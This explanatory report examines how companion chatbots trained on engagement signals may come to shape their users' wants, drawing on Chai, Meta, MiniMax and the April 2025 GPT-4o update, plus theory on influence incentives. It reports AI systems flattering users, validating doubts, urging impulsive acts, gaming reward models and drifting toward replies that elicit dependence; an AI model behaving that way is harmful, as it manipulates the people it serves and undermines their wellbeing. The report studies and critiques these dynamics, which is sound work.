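# How engagement-optimised companion chatbots may shape what their users want

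## Companion chatbots and how they are trained

A companion chatbot is a chatbot with a persistent character, offered more for an ongoing relationship than for tasks. The character may be a friend, mentor, family member or romantic partner, and many products let the user choose its background, personality and voice, as Chen and Hiniker (2026) note in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. The model writes its replies by making such predictions one after another. The maker adds a description of the character, a store of memories from earlier conversations, and human-like cues such as a pause before answering.

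### Products and users

People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that turned its users' sentences back into questions, as a psychotherapist might, and he was alarmed by how readily people opened up to it. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) traces the commercial products that followed. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014, the American app Replika followed in 2017, and Character.AI opened to the public in 2022. Replika centres on a companion that the user designs, while Character.AI hosts characters written by its users. By May 2026 Character.AI had more than eighteen million characters and over twenty million monthly users. Many smaller products compete with these two. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), which examined Replika,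 Nomi, Paradot, Linky and HiWaifu, cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025.

California and New York have both defined companion chatbots in law. California's definition covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. New York's narrower definition covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Both laws exempt customer-service bots and systems that companies market for efficiency or technical help, so it is unclear whether they cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which people now often use for companionship.

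In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) documented overlap in how people use ChatGPT and Replika. They surveyed 202 heavy users, half of them on ChatGPT and half on Replika, and interviewed 30. Some people confided in ChatGPT, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. Both groups liked the chatbots' human-like qualities, such as personalised replies, and some non-human ones, such as constant availability and endless patience.

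Estimates of how many people use AI as a companion depend heavily on the question asked. In a 2026 study, Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had looked up information with it (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Opinions of these companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland.

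The Imagining the Digital Future Center's May 2026 survey, *The Rise of AI Companions*, classed 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". The definition is broad, since it includes anyone who had used a language model to amuse themselves in the past six months. Within this group, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all online adults. 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI, so findings about dedicated companion apps may not hold for the general-purpose assistants that most of the group uses.

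### From raw text to a companion's reply

Developers build a companion chatbot in stages, which a single chat can illustrate. A hypothetical user, Ruth, opens her app at ten one evening and types that she has had a horrible day at work. Her companion, which she has named Milo, has to answer.

In the first stage, pre-training, the developers, or more often another company whose model they adopt, adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text. A model at this stage continues text and does not hold a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives the example of a large Meta model, fresh from pre-training, that was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the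 governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. Given Ruth's message, such a model might write the next paragraph of a blog post about a horrible day, or a row of comments from strangers. Its training text contains people comforting, flattering, quarrelling and pleading with one another, and it could produce any of these.

In fine-tuning, the developers continue the same prediction training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically dialogues in which a message is followed by the kind of reply they want. Afterwards, the model replies to Ruth as Milo. The choice of examples sets the style of the replies. The team behind the companion app Chai reports that it used novels because ordinary conversation data made the chatbot bland (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions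 of Users*).

Fine-tuning teaches imitation, and imitation gives the model no way to tell which of two plausible replies is the better one. For that the developers need a reward, meaning a number that training pushes the model to increase. Nobody can score millions of replies by hand, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict the reward a reply would receive. In the classic method, people see two replies to the same message and pick one. Suppose reply A tells Ruth to get some sleep and ring a friend tomorrow, while in reply B Milo says he has been thinking about her all day and asks what happened. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and a standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person picks B:

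P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The same training method works if the company labels replies by whether the user sent another message, or opened the app again the next day, rather than by their quality. The first is a measure of engagement, which means recorded use such as messages sent, session length or days active. The second bears on retention, the share of users who are still active after a given number of days. A reward model trained on these records predicts use, so its score for reply B reflects how likely Ruth is to keep typing, whether or not the reply helps her.

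The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Two features of this process strongly affect how the model ends up behaving. One is exploration, which means trying replies whose effect on reward is not yet known. Some exploration happens automatically, because a language model picks its words partly at random and occasionally produces something unusual. The other is the horizon, which is how far into the future the reward extends. A reply that keeps Ruth chatting until two in the morning does well if the reward counts tonight's messages, but may do badly if it counts her visits over the coming month, since she could wake up exhausted and delete the app.

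Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the base model, which is the language model as it was before the current stage of training. For Milo's reinforcement learning, the base model is the fine-tuned model. The penalty grows as the new model's probabilities for its replies move further from the base model's. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), the technique is widely used to preserve the model's command of language and to guard against reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well but aren't what the developers wanted. If the reward model overrated cliffhangers, for example, then without the penalty Milo might end every message with one. The penalty discourages this, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

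A cheaper method is best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The app samples n replies to Ruth's message, scores them with the reward model, and sends the one with the highest score. It can only select replies that the language model already produces. If 5% of the replies from Milo's model contain a complaint that he was lonely without her, and the reward model always ranks those replies first, Ruth sees such a complaint 5% of the time with one sample, about 19% of the time with four (1 − 0.95⁴), and about 56% of the time with sixteen.

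Companion companies use these tools. Chai's research page, *Applied Research*, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, fine-tuning and rejection sampling (methods that discard low-scoring replies), and ties improvements in the AI to higher engagement and revenue. Few companies publish this much about their methods, so the exact mix of training stages and signals is unknown for most products.

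### Preferences, desires and wants

If Ruth uses the app more after the chatbot is trained this way, several different things may have happened to her, and everyday words tend not to distinguish between them.

A preference is a ranking of options, which shows in what a person chooses or says. A desire is a motivation towards something, which the person may or may not endorse. Someone can always prefer tea to coffee without wanting either this afternoon. A person who has given up smoking may crave a cigarette after dinner and still rank not smoking first. Similarly, Ruth may sincerely rank an evening with her sister above one with Milo and still feel drawn to her phone. Neither a survey of her rankings nor a log of her app use would capture both the preference and the desire.

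Predicting a want that already exists also differs from eliciting one, which means creating it or bringing it into play. A waiter who brings a regular customer the usual soup has predicted the order. A bakery that blows the smell of fresh bread into the street elicits an appetite that passers-by did not have a minute earlier. The two can look identical in a company's records, because the customer buys in both cases. Telling them apart requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. So does identifying a preference shift, which is a change in what a person prefers compared with what they would have preferred without the system. If Ruth comes to prefer Milo's company to her sister's over three months, the app may be responsible, but she may also have fallen out with her sister.

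The comparison is harder than it sounds, because people's wants are never free of outside influence. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) argue in *The Intercepted Self* that preferences form through relationships with other people and with technology, and they point to research in which behaviour shapes preferences as well as expressing them. If that is right, Ruth never had a fixed set of desires for Milo to discover or leave alone, so the comparison has to be with the desires she would have formed in other company.

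Liking, the pleasure of an experience, can also differ from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Most people have kept eating crisps from a bowl well after they stopped enjoying them. Frequent use of an app is therefore decent evidence that people want it, but rather weak evidence that they like it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials that varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was and treated liking and wanting as separate outcomes. Relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a social bond, includes simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. Reply B, in which Milo has been thinking of Ruth all day, is a small example.

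### The question

Could a system rewarded for long-term use learn to produce the wants that keep people using it, and would its training data stop it? Schiller and colleagues raise both halves in a short passage on companion chatbots. If a model optimised for engagement elicits desire, they write, this may be "constrained somewhat by training data, but it need not be", because the model could develop an exploratory strategy for finding out what captivates people. Theirs is a philosophical paper and it reports no experiment on the point. No single study has followed the process from the training signal to a change in a person's desires, so the case has to rest on separate pieces of evidence, some from theory or simulation and some from deployed apps or trials with people. The full story needs each of these links to hold:

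1. Companies turn records of use into a reward, and that reward shapes the replies people receive.
2. Changing the user earns more of the reward than serving the wants she already has. In the strongest case the objective carries an influence incentive, which means that every policy (every rule for choosing replies) that maximises it changes the user's preferences.
3. The model can find out which replies work, and on whom.
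4. Those replies lie within reach of a model that starts from human text and pays a penalty for drifting away from its base model.
5. Apps on the market behave in ways that prolong contact. A designer can write such behaviour into a character by hand, so seeing it in an app does not prove that training produced it.
6. People who use companions repeatedly come to want things, or to want them more strongly, than they otherwise would have.

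Even if all six hold, it is still an open question whether a desire formed this way is any less the user's own. Friends and lovers shape each other's wants all the time, and people seldom consider that a harm.

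## How engagement becomes a training signal

A company that records how people use its chatbot can use those records in three ways. It can train the language model on them, which changes the replies the model tends to write. It can leave the model unchanged and use the records to choose among candidate replies, as in best-of-n selection. Or it can use them to decide which version of the product to keep, usually through an A/B test, which gives separate groups of users different versions over the same period and compares what the groups do. A/B tests also shape the chatbot, since the winning version becomes the starting point for the next one, but they do so slowly. A test that lasts a week or a month provides one comparison, while a reward model can score millions of replies a day.

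### Chai's reward model

In 2023 Irvine and colleagues, the researchers behind the Chai app, published an unusually detailed account of selecting replies by predicted engagement. They first fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available language model with six billion parameters, on novels. They then trained a far smaller reward model, based on GPT-2, to estimate from the recent conversation the probability that a candidate reply was engaging. Their data contained 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, which they graded by what the user did next.

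One label counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and K = 2 worked best. Suppose Milo sends Ruth ten replies before she puts her phone down. With K = 2, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Another label used the app's retry button, which makes the chatbot write a different reply. A reply got a 0 if the user pressed the button and a 1 otherwise. The team also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. These carried little information because 84% of them were the maximum four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star replies produced no clear gain in conversation length.

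Such labels are crude. Milo's last two replies score 0 whether Ruth stops typing because he has bored her or because he has calmed her down enough to go to sleep. Over millions of conversations, the effect of accidental endings, such as a ringing doorbell, should average out. But if a kind of reply regularly helps people finish and leave, the reward model learns to score it lower.

The app then applied best-of-n selection, with four candidate replies to each message. The team presented this as a first step towards reinforcement learning with the same reward. Drawing sixteen candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14%. The team kept to four because sixteen takes four times as much computation and slower replies can shorten conversations, as an artificial one-second delay did by 3%. Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points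 to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added 5. This favours companies with many users, because ordinary use supplies the labels for free.

The most informative test ran for thirty days. The team gave each group of new users either the plain chatbot or the same chatbot with one of three reward models. Each user kept the same system throughout but could talk to different characters.

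| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length, compared with the plain chatbot | Day-30 retention, compared with the plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These percentages are relative, so if, for example, 10 in every 100 users of the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, the best system would have kept about 13. The margins of error for the last two rows overlap, so the combined label may be no better than the retry label alone. More surprisingly, the continuation reward model lengthened conversations most but improved retention least, while the model that barely lengthened them improved retention twice as much. Perhaps users will keep chatting for an evening when replies are confusing or hold something back, but won't put up with such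 replies for a month.

The paper is unpolished, with placeholders where a few figures should be, but its design supports a causal reading if the groups were otherwise alike. Selecting replies by predicted behaviour brought more people back, though it is much less clear why. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries and retention, but not wellbeing, loneliness or sleep. They also did not ask whether users wanted anything on day 30 that they had not wanted on day 1. They assumed that people who chat for longer and return are enjoying themselves. The retention gain is consistent with that assumption, since a chatbot with fewer dull replies would keep more users without changing what they want. It is equally consistent with the chosen replies having made users feel needed.

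### Training on what users do

Chai's researchers later used similar measures to compare whole chat systems. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes retention as useful but says it may not match what is really of interest, and adds a measure of engagement, the average time spent per visiting user. Researchers at Meta went further and trained a model on users' reactions.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with Meta AI, a general-purpose assistant whose users can attach a heart emoji, or "love" reaction, to a reply. Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages. The team trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a new reply would earn one. They combined this score with scores for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on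 hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. For each prompt, the training system sampled four replies and used the highest-scoring one to update the model. This resembles Chai's selection, except that the model also learns to write more replies like the high-scoring ones.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the smaller weight raised the rate of love reactions by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively. The replies became more cheerful, and love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the larger weight also began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. Users often leave a love reaction on a closing message, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one,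 and the model learned to write them. Both versions trained on love reactions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Whether training on user behaviour produces a chatbot that prolongs contact therefore depends on which behaviour the company rewards. In this case, the reward favoured a pleasant ending.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, after controlling for how much each person used the assistant that first day. This is only a correlation, since someone who already likes the assistant will tend both to leave hearts and to return. The team found very long-term signals such as retention much harder to model and left them for future work.

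*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another group at Meta, describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the companion-style characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The group's stated goal is to increase engagement, which it divides into breadth and depth. Breadth is in effect how regularly people show up during a test week, and depth is how much those who show up at least once use the product. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the baseline in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

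The team built models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, but decided against using these predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. The predictions helped to choose which sampled replies went into the fine-tuning data, so users' behaviour still influenced what the model learned by affecting the examples it imitated.

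The team had several reasons for caution. People tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to a clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over useful questions. They also give it at the end of a chat, when they are saying thanks and good night, which rewards flattery. The predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already was and too little to the latest reply. The team was also warier because of an earlier failure with version 12. In tests on user conversations, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%, yet depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned to score well on the reward model in ways that did not carry over to people. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

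Even so, engagement guides this process throughout. Annotators judge which reply is more engaging, and the company keeps the changes that raise use. Each reinforcement learning step rewards a single reply to a fixed conversation, while the A/B test measures use over a week. Nie and colleagues also report on safety and how well the characters follow instructions, but not on whether users are better off.

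MiniMax, which develops the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, found raw user signals just as troublesome. In *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, it explains that until mid-2024 it relied heavily on A/B tests of how long users stayed with the app, how long they chatted and how many turns they took. For its newer model, M2-her, the reward in reinforcement learning is based on the behaviour of a large team of annotators who stand in for customers inside the apps. MiniMax records when an annotator regenerates, likes or dislikes a reply, or stays for a long session. It filters these records heavily, because training on raw signals can pull a model towards controversial or clickbait-like content, and it discards examples below a minimum quality even if people engaged with them.

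MiniMax reports that session duration is a good predictor of satisfaction and the number of turns is a poor one. The company does not explain how it measured satisfaction, and a long session may mean something different for an annotator at work than for a lonely customer. Its findings on the regenerate button also complicate Chai's labels, in which Irvine and colleagues treated a retry as a sign that the reply had failed. MiniMax found that users press the button mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession, because they want a perfect version of the moment, so a retry there may mark the scene they care about most.

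How far Character.AI and Replika use such methods is harder to establish. Nie and colleagues call the design and methodology of both opaque.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on user feedback occurred in a general-purpose assistant. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

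OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers that signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It initially judged that the thumbs data and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not work out how much of the effect came from the thumbs data alone.

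The checks before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the evaluation and A/B test results were positive, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was poorly suited to exposing a model that had learned to win approval, because the test and the new reward both relied largely on what users approved of in the short run.

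OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and add an early testing phase for volunteers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. If the company infers satisfaction from continued use, however, measuring it over a longer period gives a model more opportunity to raise the score by changing the user.

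Press reports put more emphasis on whether users came back. According to *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success. A candidate for the April update, known internally as HH, became the favourite in A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. On this account, the thumbs data shaped the training, and return rates then guided the choice of version.

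Some of the trouble predates the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of the first signs came in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them. The thumbs signal added in April cannot explain those emails, but other user signals might, since GPT-4o had already learned from them on a large scale. ziyunli, in notes on *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data became more appealing but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

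GPT-4o appealed strongly to some users. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model the following month, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). By OpenAI's figures, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day.

### What companies say they optimise

Three months after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI denied that it was trying to hold people's attention. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it cared more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for" than about time spent or clicks. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT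 is useful enough to come back to.

The statement plays down time spent but not return, so it is compatible with the reports that return rates were the key measure. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* cites record numbers of daily and weekly users in describing the company's growth, and sets out its case for advertising. A subscriber usually pays the same however long she chats, whereas advertising income tends to rise with use. A company that sells both subscriptions and advertising therefore has a financial reason to care about time spent, even if it never trains a model on it.

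Companies that make companions and role-play characters, such as Chai and Meta, are often more open about wanting engagement. MiniMax attributes long-term retention to a stable emotional connection between user and character, and says it continuously deepens emotional bonds.

A complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the design of Character.AI's characters entices children and puts engagement ahead of their wellbeing. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, as Law360 reported. Neither the complaint nor the agreement to settle establishes fault. Even if the complaint's allegations were proven, they would not show that Character.AI trained a model on usage records.

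### What each signal is evidence of

Suppose Ruth gives one of Milo's replies a thumbs-up, keeps chatting, comes back the following week and eventually pays for a subscription. The company could measure success by any of these, but they are evidence of different things.

Ratings are easy to learn from because each one applies to a particular reply. A thumbs-up from Ruth is fair evidence that she liked what she read, but it records only her reaction at the time, and she can like a reply that misleads her. If Milo assures her that a row at work was entirely her manager's fault, she may be grateful that night, send an email because of it, and regret the email on Friday. Ratings are also scarce, and the people who give them may differ from other users.

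Whether a user keeps chatting is an attractive training signal because it provides a label for every reply with no extra effort from the user, but it is highly ambiguous. Ruth may keep chatting because she is absorbed, confused or upset, or because she is waiting for Milo to answer a question he has dodged. When people use a chatbot as a tool, a short session can be the best outcome. People use companions partly for the conversation itself, so a long session isn't a failure, but its length is a poor guide to whether it did the user any good.

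A return the following week is better evidence that the app has some lasting value to her, since people seldom go back to something that bored or annoyed them. But people also return out of habit or loneliness, or because being away has begun to feel bad. According to the reports about HH, that version brought users back more often, but OpenAI's own specialists considered it too sycophantic. Return is also hard to train on, because dozens of replies may come before it and developers can't tell from the log which of them, if any, made the difference.

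Subscribing takes a decision and money, so it is stronger evidence that Ruth values the app. OpenAI argues, plausibly, that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe for the long haul. But people also keep paying because they have grown attached to a character or forgotten to cancel, so a long subscription doesn't show that the app has helped. Monthly payments are even harder to trace to a particular reply than return visits are, which makes them better suited to judging a whole product than to training a model.

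All four can rise whether Milo has met an old want or created a new one, and whether or not Ruth is better off. To find out whether she is, the company would need to measure something other than her use of the app, such as her sleep, her mood or how often she sees her sister, or ask her some months later whether she is glad of the time she spent. It would then need to compare her results with those of similar people who had a different version of Milo. The A/B tests that Chai and Meta run already supply comparison groups, so these companies would mainly need to add the outcome measurements.

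## Why rewarding long-term engagement can favour changing the user

A chatbot rewarded for use can increase its reward by serving its user's existing wants more skilfully or by changing them into wants that lead to more use. Which approach yields more reward depends on how much reward is lost in making the change, how much extra use follows and how far into the future use counts towards the reward.

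### A model in which the user changes

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward over the period considered. The reward function stays fixed, which suits chess because the goal of the game doesn't change. But a chatbot user may score the same reply differently in June than she did in January, possibly because of the replies she received in between.

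Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped the fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the user's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything about her that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. After an action a in state s, the process moves to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′ with probability

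T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change the person who scores the next one. "Maximise the reward" is then an incomplete instruction, because someone has to decide which θ does the scoring. A system that collects its reward as it goes along, in clicks or minutes, settles this by default: the person scores each step as she is at that step. Over a horizon of H steps, such a system maximises the expected value of

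R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ₍H−1₎(step H−1)

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement implicitly pursue it.

Their main example concerns Bob, whom an AI system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Bob initially gives being left alone 10 points and the conspiracy theories −100. Exposure turns him into a believer, who gives the theories +100 and being left alone −100. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and exposing him scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and exposing him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to convert Bob, even though he would have hated the outcome before his views changed.

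Carroll and colleagues judge influence against a policy that always does nothing. A policy influences the user if her cognitive state evolves differently under it than under inaction, and an objective carries an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the user. This deliberately broad definition covers side effects, so an objective can carry an influence incentive even if no part of the system represents the user's mind. It also covers good influence, such as a tutor's. The definition is awkward to apply to a companion, since a chatbot that does nothing never replies. A more practical comparison might be Ruth without the app, or with a plainer version of Milo.

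One theorem in the paper shows that the Bob example is part of a wider pattern. It applies when the user has two possible cognitive states, the outcome of every action is certain, and one action irreversibly switches her from the first state to the second. If the best average reward per step that a policy can earn in the long run is higher by some fixed margin after the switch than without it, then every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon makes the switch. Reaching the switch loses a fixed amount of reward, but the margin accrues at every step afterwards, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss.

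Rewarding long-term engagement can favour changing users even if they aren't pleased with the change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, both versions of a person prefer inaction to influence. The first version gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while the second gives them 25 and 20. The real-time objective still favours influence at every step but the last, because the second version scores both options higher. Minutes of use can work the same way. If Ruth became dependent on Milo and chatted for longer, that would count as a gain under the objective, even if she would have said, both before and after the change, that she would rather he had left her alone.

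### How far ahead the reward looks

Whether changing a user's wants earns more reward can depend on how many days the reward covers. In an invented example, Ruth's present wants lead her to spend 20 minutes a day with Milo, a companion chatbot. Milo's replies could give her wants centred on him, after which she would spend 50 minutes a day. To represent any engagement lost in making this change, suppose she spends no time with Milo for the first three days. If the reward is total minutes over H days, leaving her wants alone earns 20H and changing them earns 50(H − 3), so changing them earns more when H is greater than 5. If the changed Ruth burns out and deletes the app after day 30, changing her wants earns at most 1,350 minutes, and leaving them alone earns more again once H reaches 68.

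| Horizon in days | Leave her wants alone | Change them | Change them, and she quits after day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 140 | 200 | 200 |
| 30 | 600 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| 67 | 1,340 | 3,200 | 1,350 |
| 68 | 1,360 | 3,250 | 1,350 |

Changing Ruth increases her total minutes with Milo when they are counted over six days or more. If she quits after day 30, that advantage disappears at 68 days. A company that compared versions of Milo over a week or a month would pick the one that changes her, and would need almost ten weeks of data to discover that this choice had lost it minutes.

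Many systems have no fixed cut-off and instead discount the future, multiplying each day's reward by a factor γ for every day of delay. Without the burnout, changing Ruth then earns more total reward when 50γ³ is greater than 20, or when γ is above about 0.74. A system at that threshold is quite short-sighted, since it counts a minute of use a week from now as only about 12% of a minute today.

Lengthening a system's planning horizon can create an incentive to influence users, and lengthening it further can remove that incentive. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, influence becomes worthwhile at a horizon of 6 steps and stops being worthwhile at 16. In their clickbait example, the incentive is there from the start and a longer horizon removes it. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned, so she engages less later. A recommender with a horizon of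 one step always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues also warn that a longer horizon might replace clickbait with addiction, which takes more steps to bring about and is rewarded later.

For companions, there is some reason to distrust short horizons too. AI companies typically train on preferences that people express within a single interaction, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* notes that this is when relationship-seeking AI appeals most. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for wellbeing, argues that single-session labels favour agreement and validation even when these work against people's longer-term interests. As long as the reward still measures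 use, a longer horizon would help with harms that eventually drive people away but not with harms that keep them coming back.

### Short-sighted training inside a longer loop

Most reward models that companies have described score one reply at a time. This looks like a safeguard, because training can't reward a reply for what the user does a month later if it has no data from that time.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how such a safeguard can fail. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would adopt the behaviour, and hidden otherwise. Training only on immediate reward is one way to hide incentives for behaviour whose benefits come later.

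They tested this with an agent that repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gains half a point immediately and costs a full point at the next step. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect, and under ordinary training agents almost always did. They then added an outer loop that trains many agents side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast the agents learn. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, even though each still trained only on its immediate reward. Agents that happened to cooperate did better over time, so the outer loop copied them.

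Cooperation also emerged without a longer horizon, when the outer loop compared agents after every step. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated just before too, and is already benefiting.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which readers grow more interested in whatever the recommender puts at the top. They built this drift in interests into the simulation, and the outer loop made it faster and larger. With the outer loop, the recommenders also learned more quickly to predict clicks. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

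A company runs a similar outer loop by hand when it compares versions of its chatbot by thirty-day retention, as Chai did, and keeps the winner. Suppose an accident of training makes one version of Milo mention missing Ruth slightly more often than another, and the two are otherwise identical. The reward model covers only her next few messages. But if that version's users come to want his company more and return in greater numbers, the company keeps it and builds the next version from it, even though nobody intended this effect. This selection is much weaker than in the experiments, though. The simulated news service compared twenty recommenders every ten steps, whereas Meta's account of its companion characters describes fifteen versions in total.

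Repeated retraining can have a similar effect without any competition between versions. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the item with the best predicted long-term result, such as the length of the whole session. The company deploys it, retrains the predictor on the resulting data and repeats. Each choice is greedy, but the predictions include the effects of the system's later choices. They show that this cycle amounts to a standard method of reinforcement learning and, if the predictions are accurate enough, converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. The effective horizon is therefore best understood as the horizon of the longest-term measure the company predicts. By this reasoning, Chai's label for whether a user sends at least two more messages gives a horizon of only a few minutes, and a label for returning on day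 30 would give a horizon of a month. Real services fall short of this ideal because predictions of long-term behaviour are poor and users change for unrelated reasons.

### What recommender systems have shown

The worry that algorithms might change their users to increase engagement predates companion chatbots. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it widely known with his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks can get more of them if it makes people more predictable instead of learning what they like, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

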